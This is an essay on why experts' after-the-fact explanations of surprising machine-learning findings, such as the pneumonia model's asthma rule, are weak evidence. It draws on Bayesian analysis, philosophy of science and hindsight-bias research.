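# Expert After-the-Fact Explanation of Surprising Model Findings as a Failure of Oversight

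## What it means to explain a surprising finding after the fact

An after-the-fact explanation is a reason someone gives for a result they already know. Experts often give them in machine learning work. A program finds an unexpected pattern in data, and an expert such as a doctor or biologist judges whether it makes sense. Many researchers count that judgement as a safeguard, but it can be a weak one because experts can often find a reason for a pattern even when it is false. The best-known example comes from a pneumonia project in the mid-1990s.

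### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The team tried several kinds of model on hospital records, including a rule learner, a program that writes its predictions as if-then statements. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The rule looks backwards, because you would expect a disease of the airways to make a lung infection more dangerous.

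The medical explanation was that patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. On this account, the rule described the records accurately but was dangerous to use for admissions, because a hospital that followed it would send asthmatic patients home without the care that was keeping them alive.

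The team could easily delete the asthma rule, but they also gave up the project's most accurate model, a neural network whose workings nobody could read. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method, though on another the gap was only about 0.02. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too, and it might have picked up others like it. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment, and the network learns that pregnancy is protective. The team went ahead with logistic regression, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

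Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new model on records from the same project, covering 14,199 hospital patients, of whom about 11% died. The model used 46 features, which are measurable properties such as a patient's age or whether they have asthma. It gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves up to get a patient's risk, so a doctor can look at any curve and redraw it. The model learned the asthma pattern again, along with several other odd ones.

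### The other odd patterns

The table lists the oddities that Caruana and colleagues discuss, with the explanations they offer.

| Pattern in the model | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease lowers risk | These patients may get earlier and more aggressive care, as with asthma |
| A history of chest pain lowers risk | The same |
| Risk does not vary for heart rates between 40 and 120 | The data contain no heart rates in that range; normal rates apparently appear as zero |
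| Patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test) have lower risk | Doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy |
| Risk jumps at age 67 | Retirement, with its changes in activity, insurance and access to care |
| Risk jumps at age 86 | Doctors may treat the over-85s differently, or the jump is an artefact |
| Risk stops rising after 85 | Treatment works equally well at those ages, or other illnesses kill first, or the model missed the rise |
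| Risk drops above age 100 | Probably chance, or else a genetically distinct group of "successful agers" |
| Among cancer patients, the youngest have the highest risk | Probably childhood cancers that doctors had not cured by age 18 |

Caruana and colleagues hedge nearly all of this. They write "we suspect" and "one possible explanation", and they say the lung disease and chest pain patterns need further investigation. They also warn that details of the curves could come from chance, from other variables (measured or unmeasured) or from something real. They propose retraining on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 persists, but do not report doing so.

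Heart rate is the exception, because there they went back to the data and found the gap, and the documentation supports them. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) note in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that the database records both normal and missing values as zero. This casts doubt on the explanation of the kidney test, because nobody can tell from these records which patients went without the test and which had a normal result. The patients with a zero may have done better because most of them had healthy kidneys. Doctors' ordering habits could still explain the finding, but the data don't require that explanation.

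The 2015 list of features has "history of chest pain" where the 1997 list has "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that is a common symptom of pneumonia itself. These are probably the same column, and if so, the explanation was for a feature with a misleading name. The explanation works about as well for either meaning, since pain of any kind may get a patient seen sooner.

Researchers have continued to offer explanations for the drop above age 100. Weld and Bansal, in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), suggest that patients get more aggressive care once they reach the "magic" 100. But very few patients in the data were over 95, and Caruana and colleagues point out that their error bars are consistent with no drop. The physicians in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on tools for editing such models, were more careful. They wanted the drop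 removed unless there was robust evidence that people over 100 really are safer.

### Whether anyone tested the asthma explanation

There is no known published test of the intensive-care explanation. The 46 features include nothing about treatment or admission to intensive care, so no one could have tested the explanation with a model that used only those features. The rule itself does not appear in the project's early papers either. Caruana and colleagues cite *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) for the rule learner, but both that paper and the 1997 study mention asthma only as one variable among many.

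*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used better data, covering 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home, and recording certain admissions to intensive care. Someone could have used these data to check whether the asthmatic patients went to intensive care more often and how those treated at home fared.

Later accounts state the explanation more firmly. Weld and Bansal write that Caruana and colleagues "checked the data" before reaching it, although the 2015 paper describes no such check. The 2015 paper says that asthmatic patients "usually" went to intensive care, while Murdoch and colleagues' *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) says that all of them received aggressive care. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey for economists, also presents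 the explanation as settled fact. *Interpretability, Then What?* is unusual in still saying that it "could be" the reason.

There is weak evidence that intensive care may not be the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients with severe sepsis* compares patients who were all already in intensive care, so admission cannot account for differences between them. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, against 34.4% of those without asthma. But the illness was severe sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), the stable-asthma group had only 125 people, and the figures are not adjusted for age or other illnesses. The intensive-care explanation may well be right about pneumonia, but it has never been tested.

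### From search to acceptance

The same sequence of events turns up far from pneumonia:

1. A discovery system searches some data. The term covers any automated method that searches data and reports patterns, from a program that ranks features to an AI research agent that runs its own analyses and writes them up.
2. The system reports a surprising finding, meaning a pattern the expert would not have predicted.
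3. Someone shows the finding to an expert and asks about it.
4. The expert supplies a reason.
5. The team accepts or rejects the finding.

A team is doing a plausibility check when it decides the last step by asking whether the finding makes sense given what is already known about the subject.

An expert who explains a model's output sees only the patterns that survived selection. In the 1997 study, the rule learner produced a pool of 738 rules, and the 2015 model kept ten of 1,035 possible pairs of features. The expert also already knows the direction of each pattern and needs only to find a reason for it.

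In the pneumonia project, the experts' explanation was a reason not to use the pattern, but elsewhere a good explanation more often leads people to accept one. In both cases, how much the explanation should change anyone's mind depends on how much more often experts can explain true patterns than false ones. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio.

### Three errors that a good explanation can hide

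A pattern may be noise, because any set of records contains coincidences and a model that searches extensively will pick up some of them. This is known as overfitting. The drop in risk above age 100 could well be one of these coincidences. People have proposed a genetic explanation and a social one, both sensible, but there is nothing to explain if the drop is not real. Checking for it in a new sample of very old patients would help much more than a third explanation.

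Other patterns are real in one dataset but worthless outside it because they come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label (the outcome the model has to predict) there but has no bearing on the condition of interest. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) describe a simple case in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* If a team collects its sick patients from one source and its healthy patients from another, then numbers them in order, the patient number predicts the disease.

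No doctor would defend a patient number as a predictor, but accidents in how a team assembles its data can produce patterns that look much more medically plausible. Lasko and colleagues also describe models that predict sepsis. Researchers commonly cut off a patient's record when sepsis begins, but keep the whole hospital stay for patients who never had it. Events shortly before discharge, such as weaning from a ventilator, then predict the absence of sepsis because of where the researchers cut the records. A doctor who saw this pattern would readily explain that patients who come off a ventilator are getting better, which is true but would hide the flaw in the data.

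A pattern can hold up in new patients even when the stated cause is wrong. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated a world where diabetes causes kidney disease and also leads doctors to prescribe insulin. They left diabetes out of the data, trained a model on 20,000 simulated patients and tested it on 100,000 more. The model predicted kidney disease well, with an AUC of 0.80, and insulin was its strongest predictor. Someone could wrongly explain this by saying that insulin damages the kidneys, and patients who stopped taking insulin on that advice would probably get sicker.

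The asthma explanation is open to the same doubt. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), a set of slides for a talk, adds a second reason for the pattern: people with asthma often seek care sooner. Both reasons can be true, but they have different consequences. If intensive care saves these patients, sending them home could kill them. If they mostly arrive earlier in the illness, when they are less sick, sending them home may be nearly as safe as the model implies.

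### What the reviewer is there to do

Caruana's slides put the case for human review bluntly: an expert must be able to understand a model and edit it before anyone uses it on patients. The reviewer at this step is supposed to stop false or harmful findings and let sound ones through, using knowledge that the data lack. (Researchers have since run trials on how well clinicians manage this when they can see what a diagnostic model relied on.)

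The asthma rule shows why people want such a reviewer. A program working only from those 46 features could not discover that asthmatic patients were getting special treatment, so it took someone who knew how hospitals work. But the expert's explanation was also hard to check, because the records left out the treatment and so could not confirm it.

The obvious experiment, assigning pneumonia patients to hospital or home at random, is also ruled out. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that it would produce the ideal dataset but would be unethical, because some very sick people would end up at home. In The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), Derek Metcalf compares experts who interpret the output of opaque models to fortune-tellers. He notes that in chess, the engine's moves are as close to optimal as anyone can tell. Most fields have no comparably reliable reference.

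Plausibility checks can also lead reviewers to reject good findings. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, older people are more likely to develop kidney disease, yet the model learned that age lowers the risk. This happened because it was trained only on hospital patients, and older people are in hospital for many other reasons. The pattern accurately describes hospital patients, so a hospital would do well to keep it, but a reviewer would be tempted to remove it as backwards.

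Lasko and colleagues make a more basic complaint about the pneumonia case, and it seems right. The model predicted how likely a patient was to survive with ordinary hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. The original researchers stated in both their 1995 and 1997 papers that they assumed patients at very low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. The asthma pattern was a sign that this assumption fails for some patients. The remedy in 2015, though, was to edit the asthma term and any others that looked counterintuitive.

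That remedy works only for failures that look strange. Suppose a symptom doubles the risk of death in hospital but would multiply it by ten at home. The model's curve for that symptom slopes upward, as a doctor would expect, so nobody questions it.

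## How much an expert's explanation counts as evidence

An expert who reviews a model's findings works like a diagnostic test, where coming up with an explanation is a positive result. A test for a disease is useful if sick people test positive much more often than healthy people do. If nearly everyone tests positive, a positive result means very little, even if the test never misses a sick person.

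Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that result should count. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after an explanation = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(explanation found | finding true) / P(explanation found | finding false)

P(A | B) means the probability of A given B. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

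The ratio also depends on the kind of error, because an expert may be good at catching wrong causes but useless at catching noise or shortcuts. For example, a doctor may know that insulin does not damage kidneys but have no way to tell a coincidence from a real pattern.

### A worked example

Suppose a discovery system reports 1,000 candidate findings, of which 50 are true. Experts can explain 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, and the team approves whatever the experts can explain. These numbers are only illustrative. (A team could measure its own experts' rates by mixing in findings it knows to be false.)

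On average, the experts explain 47.5 of the 50 true findings and 760 of the 950 false ones. The team therefore approves about 808 findings, of which about 5.9% are true, barely above the 5% it started with. An explanation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so it raises the odds that a finding is true from 1:19 to 1:16.

If the experts could explain only 20% of the false findings, the team would approve about 238 findings, and 20% of those would be true. The table keeps the 95% fixed and shows how the result changes with the share of false findings that experts can explain.

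| False findings that experts can explain | Likelihood ratio | Findings approved | Share of approved findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 950 | 5% |
| 80% | 1.19 | about 808 | 5.9% |
| 50% | 1.9 | about 523 | 9.1% |
| 20% | 4.75 | about 238 | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 95 | 50% |

Getting better at explaining true findings would hardly help. If experts could explain every true finding and 80% of false ones, their explanations would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. More knowledge improves the check only if it makes false findings harder to explain, and it might make them easier, since someone who knows more mechanisms has more possible explanations to choose from.

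In this example, experts would be more useful for rejecting findings than for confirming them, because a failure to explain is more informative than an explanation. They would fail to explain 2.5 true findings and 190 false ones, so only 1.3% of the findings they rejected would be true. But this assumes that experts can explain 95% of true findings, which is generous for surprising ones, because a real discovery may have no explanation in existing knowledge. If experts could explain 60% of the true findings and 80% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.75, and an explanation would count slightly against a finding.

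A good track record can also be misleading. If 800 of the 1,000 findings are true, and the experts again explain 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, they approve 920 findings, of which 83% are true. This makes them look like excellent judges, but 80% would have been true if the team had approved everything.

### Explaining the opposite result

Intensive care could explain the asthma rule, but if the records had shown the reverse, a doctor could have cited the patients' diseased airways. Since a sensible explanation was available either way, finding one does not help us decide which way the pattern really goes.

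Suppose a finding is false because the truth is the other way round. If experts can explain 95% of true findings and also 95% of their reversals, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Noise leads to much the same result. A coincidence is about as likely to point one way as the other, and an expert who can explain both directions can explain it wherever it happens to point. (Psychologists have run experiments on how readily people do this.)

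Karl Popper made a similar complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he thought their supporters could always adjust them afterward to fit whatever had happened, so the theories never risked being wrong. Mathematical models can have the same fault. Pitt and Myung warn in *When a good fit can be bad* that a model of human thinking may fit the data well for reasons unrelated to how people think, such as overfitting.

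Experts usually find one direction easier to explain than the other, but this doesn't make their explanations evidence for surprising findings if those findings are the ones that ran the unexpected way. Suppose experts can explain 95% of patterns that run the way they expect and 65% of patterns that run the other way. They would then explain 80% of noise, as in the worked example, and if true patterns mostly ran the expected way, an explanation would be weak evidence that a pattern is true. But among patterns that ran the unexpected way, experts can explain 65% whether they are true or false, so the ratio is back to 1. The experts had already used their knowledge of the likely direction when they found the pattern surprising.

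A finding with an explanation can still be true. The asthma pattern, for example, may well be real, but the evidence for it has to come from something other than the fact that experts can explain it.

### Adding more reviewers

Suppose the team tries to remedy this by having three experts review each finding in the worked example and approving only those that all three can explain. If their verdicts were independent, the ratio would be 1.19 cubed, or about 1.67, and 8.1% of the approved findings would be true. With three of the better experts, who can explain only 20% of false findings, the ratio would be about 107, and about 85% of the approved findings would be true.

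Independence here means that once you know whether a finding is true, one expert's verdict does not help you predict another's. Experts with the same training are unlikely to be independent. They know the same mechanisms, so if one can explain a false finding, the others usually can too. If all three always agree, the extra two add no evidence, and the shares stay at 5.9% and 20%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Eric Barnes argues that a credible scientist's endorsement of a theory counts as evidence because it implies that the scientist has background reasons for it. On this view, a second reviewer with the same background as the first adds little evidence, since their reasons are largely the same. Barnes also allows that some scientists endorse a theory more strongly than their own evidence warrants, perhaps under social pressure. A junior reviewer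 could easily do this after hearing a senior colleague's explanation.

Repeating the analysis on new patients would help much more. Suppose a repeat confirms 80% of true findings and 5% of findings that are only noise, so it is 16 times as likely to confirm a true finding as a noise finding. If all the false findings are noise, the repeat alone would raise the share of true findings from 5% to about 46%. Running it on findings that one expert had already approved would raise the share to 50%, so the expert adds about four percentage points. A repeat at the same hospital would not catch a shortcut, though, because the new patients' records would probably contain it too.

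### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a result supports a hypothesis less if someone built the hypothesis to fit it, which they call accommodation, than if the hypothesis predicted it. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) explains that most now distinguish the two by whether the hypothesis was designed to fit the result, not by which came first. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory accounted for it, but many philosophers count it as a prediction because Einstein apparently did not use it to build the theory. An after-the-fact explanation of a surprising finding is usually a clear case of accommodation.

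Lipton (1998), in *Cambridge Contributions*, illustrates the case against accommodation (fitting a hypothesis to data already known) with two boys shooting arrows at barns. One hits a bull's-eye that was already there, while the other shoots first and then paints a bull's-eye around his arrow. We give the second boy much less credit, and accommodated hypotheses may seem to deserve less credit for the same reason.

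Lipton thinks this is a bad argument, and his objection is the strongest reply to anyone who distrusts after-the-fact explanations. We learn from the story which boy is the better archer, but in science we care about the hypothesis, not the person who thought of it. Different data would have refuted a hypothesis made to fit the results, just as they would have refuted one that predicted the results. The scientist would then have come up with another hypothesis, but that doesn't affect how well the actual data support this one.

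A hypothesis built from the data can have excellent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Colin Howson in which you draw a large number of tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and count how many are black. You then propose that the share of black tickets in the urn is close to the share you drew. In Deborah Mayo's example, you average a class's test scores and announce the result as the class's mean score. Mayo explains that a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass a good test, and a false claim about the mean could not have fitted those scores. Her standard concerns the same thing as the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and after-the-fact explanations fail it when experts can explain most false findings.

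Rubin applies the reply to HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. In *Does It Matter If Hypothesizing*, Rubin (2022) argues that readers can judge the theory, methods and statistics without knowing when the researcher formed the hypothesis. His summary of *The costs of HARKing* adds that a hypothesis cannot be overfitted to a chance result if the researcher deduced it from earlier theory and evidence. This seems right, but deduction is a demanding standard because the earlier theory has to imply the result, not merely allow it, and much medical knowledge allows results in either direction.

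Scientists disagree about whether correctly predicting new phenomena is better evidence for a theory than explaining known ones. Schindler put this question to 492 scientists in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*. Predictions were rated as better evidence by 54.7% of natural scientists and 36.4% of social scientists. The most common answer among social scientists, at 42.5%, was that the two count the same.

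The philosophers in these debates mostly take the data for granted and ask how well the data support the hypothesis. But in a plausibility check, the finding itself is in doubt, and the team uses the explanation as support for the finding.

Using an explanation to check whether a finding is plausible is circular if the finding is the only reason to believe the explanation. Popper made a broader objection. He thought it was circular to explain a fact with a theory when that fact is the only reason to believe the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this arguably a mistake, because the fact is evidence for the theory while the theory only explains the fact. In a plausibility check, however, the explanation also serves as evidence for the finding, so the objection applies.

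An expert's after-the-fact explanation needs independent support, and John Worrall's account of accommodation shows where that support has to come from. In his example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of any particular kind of light. A physicist can shine sodium light through two slits and calculate its wavelength from the light and dark bands that appear. The bands support the claim that sodium light has that wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave.

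The asthma explanation has a similar structure. It starts from the general idea that doctors treat some patients more aggressively than others, and the odd pattern is then used to infer which patients those are. Caruana and colleagues used the same idea to explain several of their model's other odd patterns. The idea is reasonable but flexible enough to fit nearly any oddity in hospital records. Admission records showing that asthmatic patients went to intensive care more often would have been separate evidence for the asthma explanation, and just as good if someone had looked for them only after seeing the rule.

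### What timing can still reveal

Worrall denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself, and defends this view against Patrick Maher in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013). Maher's best-known example is about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 are correct. The hypothesis and the data are identical, but you would trust the second person far more about the last toss, because predicting 99 tosses correctly by luck is extremely unlikely.

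In reply, Marc Lange supposes that the coin alternates perfectly between tails and heads, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers. You would then trust both people about equally, since anyone can see the pattern. Timing seems to matter most when you can't judge the hypothesis directly and have to judge the person or method that produced it.

Weak predictivism, a moderate position that Dellsén describes as widely accepted, holds that a successful prediction is a sign of some other virtue, such as a reliable method. According to Roger White, a hypothesis's fit with the data is evidence that the person who proposed it is good at finding the truth, unless they designed it to fit, because the design is then enough to explain the fit. A doctor who explains a known finding has shown an ability to explain findings, which is different from an ability to tell which ones are true.

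Lipton also ends up favouring prediction, but his reason is that a scientist who knows the answer may fudge a theory, perhaps unconsciously, by adding awkward extras to make it fit. A scientist who doesn't know the answer has no reason to do this, because they would not know which extras to add. Lipton compares this to a double-blind drug trial, where doctors judge patients more reliably because they do not know who got the drug. By the same logic, an expert's opinion on which way a pattern should run is worth more if the expert gives it before seeing the result.

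Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, tentatively suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. For statistical models there are ways to do this. One is the Akaike Information Criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

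Here k is the number of settings the modeller can adjust. A more flexible model fits the data better but receives a larger penalty. Hitchcock and Sober argue that if you can calculate this score for two models, you don't need to know which one was built after its author saw the data. Timing is useful when you don't know how someone built the model.

An expert's explanation can almost never be penalized for its flexibility the way a statistical model can be penalized for its number of parameters. Nobody can count the adjustable parts in a doctor's knowledge of medicine, or the mechanisms the doctor considered and dropped before settling on one. The fact that the doctor had already seen the finding is therefore a good reason for caution.

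Timing can also count in favour of accommodation. Dellsén points out that a scientist already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to fake or manipulate the data, whereas one who forms the hypothesis afterwards could not have altered the data to suit it. So when an expert explains an unexpected pattern, there is somewhat less reason to suspect fraud, but the pattern could still come from noise or shortcuts.

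After-the-fact explanations are easier to defend as ideas to test than as evidence. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for this use of attribution tools, which score how much each feature contributed to a model's output. Oh responds to the worry that people read their own beliefs into the scores by pointing out that human experts have confirmation bias too. This offers little reassurance to a team that relies on a human expert to check the software.

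Oh's main example is more persuasive. Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Their best model relied on nerve structures and two types of hormone-producing cell, but not on the insulin-producing cells that researchers would have expected. Besides explaining this, the team directly measured features of the tissue, including the distance between fat cells and the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, they found that this distance was shorter in people with diabetes. The result could have been different, so the measurement was a real test of whether the fat cells were closer. The researchers suspect that the fat cells harm the hormone-producing cells, but that needs a separate test.

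## Why experts can explain a result and its opposite

The worked example assumed that experts can explain 80% of false findings, but psychologists have studied how easily people find reasons for false claims since at least the 1940s. Much of this work examines how knowing a result affects people's judgement.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes was. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war ended, with a different ending for each group, so three of the four read something false. The table gives the average answers of one set of students in Jerusalem, with 20 in each group.

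| Outcome | Estimate from students who had read no ending | Estimate from students who had read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending thought it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it. The effect was larger for endings that the uninformed students had thought unlikely, which suggests it would also be larger for surprising findings.

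The students also rated how much each fact in the account had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. In a group of Hebrew-speaking students, those who believed the British had won rated its importance at 5.78 on average, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. The account contained facts that fit either outcome, and students gave more weight to the ones that fit the ending they had read. Experts have far more background to choose from than the 150 words these students read.

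Asking people to set the ending aside did not help much. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and their estimates for the ending they had read were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending overestimated by 8.7 points. They also gave more reasons for their answers than students who had read no ending. Fischhoff suggests that people who know what happened know where to look for reasons.

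Fischhoff concedes that it can be sensible to revise an estimate after learning an outcome, since you would learn something about the first four wars from a fifth of the same kind. But the students revised their estimates whether the ending they read was true or false. Still, only about 2% of those who had read an ending said it had been certain.

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, tested the same idea on scientific results. They were interested in people who hear about a study and say its results were too predictable to be worth running it. Participants read descriptions of experiments, including one that tested whether a virgin rat injected with a new mother's blood would start to care for pups. Some participants learned the result of the first trial, while others only considered what they would think if it came out that way. Those who knew the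 result found it less surprising and thought a repeat was more likely to give the same result. Asking them to explain the opposite result reduced this effect but did not remove it.

This experiment is closer to a plausibility check than the Gurkha experiment, because the participants judged whether a finding would hold up. Despite having no more evidence about later trials, the participants who knew the result trusted it more than those who had imagined it.

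### Whether hindsight bias replicates

Both experiments are about fifty years old and have replicated fairly well, although psychologists have had trouble repeating many of the field's older results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and Slovic and Fischhoff's first with 608, and found the bias in both. The average effect was 0.60 standard deviations for the historical events and 0.40 for the scientific results, the latter according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. With an effect of 0.40, the average person who knows the result is more confident in it than about two thirds of the people who don't.

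FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications of Fischhoff's experiment, by Pinto (2024) and by Seda and colleagues (2025), though the entries are worded so similarly that they may describe the same Brazilian study. That study had 431 participants and found no difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. *A meta-analysis of research on hindsight bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004), an older and much broader review, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

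In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) expected to find the bias for research results but mostly did not. They gave short descriptions of four studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 psychology students. Some participants saw no results, some saw the results, and some saw the results with an explanation. The three groups gave similar forecasts of whether the results would replicate, except for one study in the student sample.

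This is evidence against a large effect, but the study's design probably made one harder to detect. Before rating anything, participants in every group had to explain why the study might have come out differently. Those who did not know the result had also just explained why the actual result might occur. Everyone had therefore thought about both possibilities, which reviewers of a surprising finding often do not do.

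Hindsight bias seems real but modest. It is enough to make a reviewer somewhat too comfortable with a false finding, but too small to explain why experts would accept nearly all false findings. That would also require people to be good at finding reasons for results that are the opposite of the true ones.

### Findings turned back to front

In a 1949 review of *The American Soldier*, a huge study of American servicemen in the Second World War, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld listed the opposite of several findings as if they were the real results. *Everything Is Obvious Once You Know The Answer* quotes his claims that men from the countryside were usually in better spirits than men from cities, that southerners stood the heat of the South Sea Islands better than northerners, and that better-educated men had more psychological symptoms. Lazarsfeld asked why anyone would spend so much money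 to establish such obvious things, then revealed that he had reversed them all.

Read the Sequences' *Hindsight Devalues Science* retells the list of false findings with a reason for each, such as that southerners are used to hot weather. The true findings are just as easy to explain. Yang, in *Is Common Sense Truly Sensible?*, points out that men from the country were used to hard living, while city men were used to crowds, chains of command and dress codes. Either group might have adapted better to the army, and city men did. Lazarsfeld reported only that southerners coped no better with heat than northerners, so the explanation about hot weather accounts for a difference that did not exist.

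Lazarsfeld's list shows that reversed findings can sound plausible, but not how often they do. It was not an experiment, and nobody counted how many readers believed it. Scientific American's *The Anti-Predictor* describes the claim about rural soldiers as a "pedagogical hoax". Lazarsfeld also chose the items himself, presumably because the reversed versions sounded good, and plenty of findings sound ridiculous when reversed.

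For her 1983 Stanford dissertation, Daphna Baratz showed college students social science findings alongside their opposites. One real finding was that people spend a larger share of their income in prosperous times than in a recession. Students tended to say they would have predicted both the finding and its opposite.

In *Research on teaching* (1995), Lily Wong reported a similar experiment with people who had relevant experience. For each of 12 studies of teaching methods, teachers and others read either the real result or its opposite, sometimes with an explanation, and rated how obvious it was. Reversed results often seemed obvious to them too, and classroom experience did little to prevent this. Munnich and colleagues, summarizing the experiment, report that adding an explanation made a result seem more obvious.

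A teacher who rates a claim as obvious might still pick the right answer when shown the claim beside its opposite, so a rating of obviousness is not quite a judgment of truth. But reviewers of a discovery system's output, like Wong's teachers, usually see a claim without its opposite, because the system reports each pattern in only one direction.

Participants in Munnich and colleagues' own experiments could explain opposite results when they had to. One question was why watching more television at a young age would lead to a lower risk of language delay. In another study, on age and memory of a crime scene, participants who had to explain why older people would remember more usually mentioned better attention, experience or brain development. People gave much the same kinds of answers whether or not they knew the real result.

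### Explanations that outlive their evidence

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether people drop their explanation of a finding once they learn that the finding was wrong. Participants read two case studies of firefighters, one successful and one not. The successful firefighter took risks in some participants' case studies and was cautious in others'. Some participants then wrote down why risk-taking and success might be related in the way they had seen. Later the experimenters told them that the case studies were fictitious.

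Participants who had read about a successful risk-taker still tended to think that risk-takers make better firefighters, and the other group still tended to think the opposite. The two case studies were fictional, and would have been weak evidence even if they had been real. The experimenters concluded that explaining the relationship was part of the reason these beliefs persisted.

Someone who explains why bold firefighters succeed probably draws on things they already believed, perhaps that fires spread fast and hesitation gets people killed. Those beliefs still seem to support the conclusion after the case studies are withdrawn. The participant isn't being completely irrational, because fires do spread fast. But the other group drew on equally true beliefs, such as that reckless people get hurt, and reached the opposite conclusion.

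A team reviewing a model has reason to look for data errors before asking an expert to explain a pattern. If an engineer traces the pattern to a coding mistake after the expert has explained it, people may continue to believe it even after the team removes it from the report.

An explanation supplied by someone else may reduce surprise even more. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Maguire and colleagues (2011) in which participants read about a person who overslept on the day of an important meeting. Those who read that a power cut had stopped the alarm were less surprised than those who had to think of a reason themselves. The experiment used an everyday story rather than a scientific finding, but it suggests that readers may be less surprised by a result when the report also explains it.

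### Clinicians who saw links that were not there

Most participants in the studies described so far were students or members of the public. The classic work on trained professionals is Loren and Jean Chapman's *Genesis of popular but erroneous psychodiagnostic observations* (1967). It concerns the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure and a psychologist looks for signs of the patient's problems in the drawing.

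The Chapmans first asked practising clinicians what they had noticed in their own patients. The clinicians largely agreed with one another, reporting, for example, that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes and that men worried about their masculinity drew broad shoulders or muscles. Research on the test had mostly failed to find these links.

The Chapmans then showed undergraduates a set of drawings, each labelled with symptoms of the patient who had supposedly made it. They had paired the drawings and symptoms so that the two were unrelated. The students, who knew nothing about the test, still reported many of the same links as the clinicians. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation. It most likely comes from ordinary associations, such as eyes with watchfulness and muscles with manliness, which the clinicians' years of seeing patients had not corrected.

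In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) note that people in the Chapmans' earlier study continued to see the expected link even when the materials contained the opposite one, and that the expected links stopped them from noticing real ones. In a study of the Rorschach inkblot test, the Chapmans (1969) found that clinicians most often relied on signs that research did not support and rarely mentioned the few that it did. Starr and Katkin (1969) also found illusory correlations with a test in which patients complete sentences.

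The people who saw links in the mismatched drawings were students, while the clinicians only listed the links they believed in. The experiment therefore does not directly measure how clinicians would have done with the same materials. Still, the match between the students' links and the clinicians' is hard to explain if the clinicians had learned theirs from patients.

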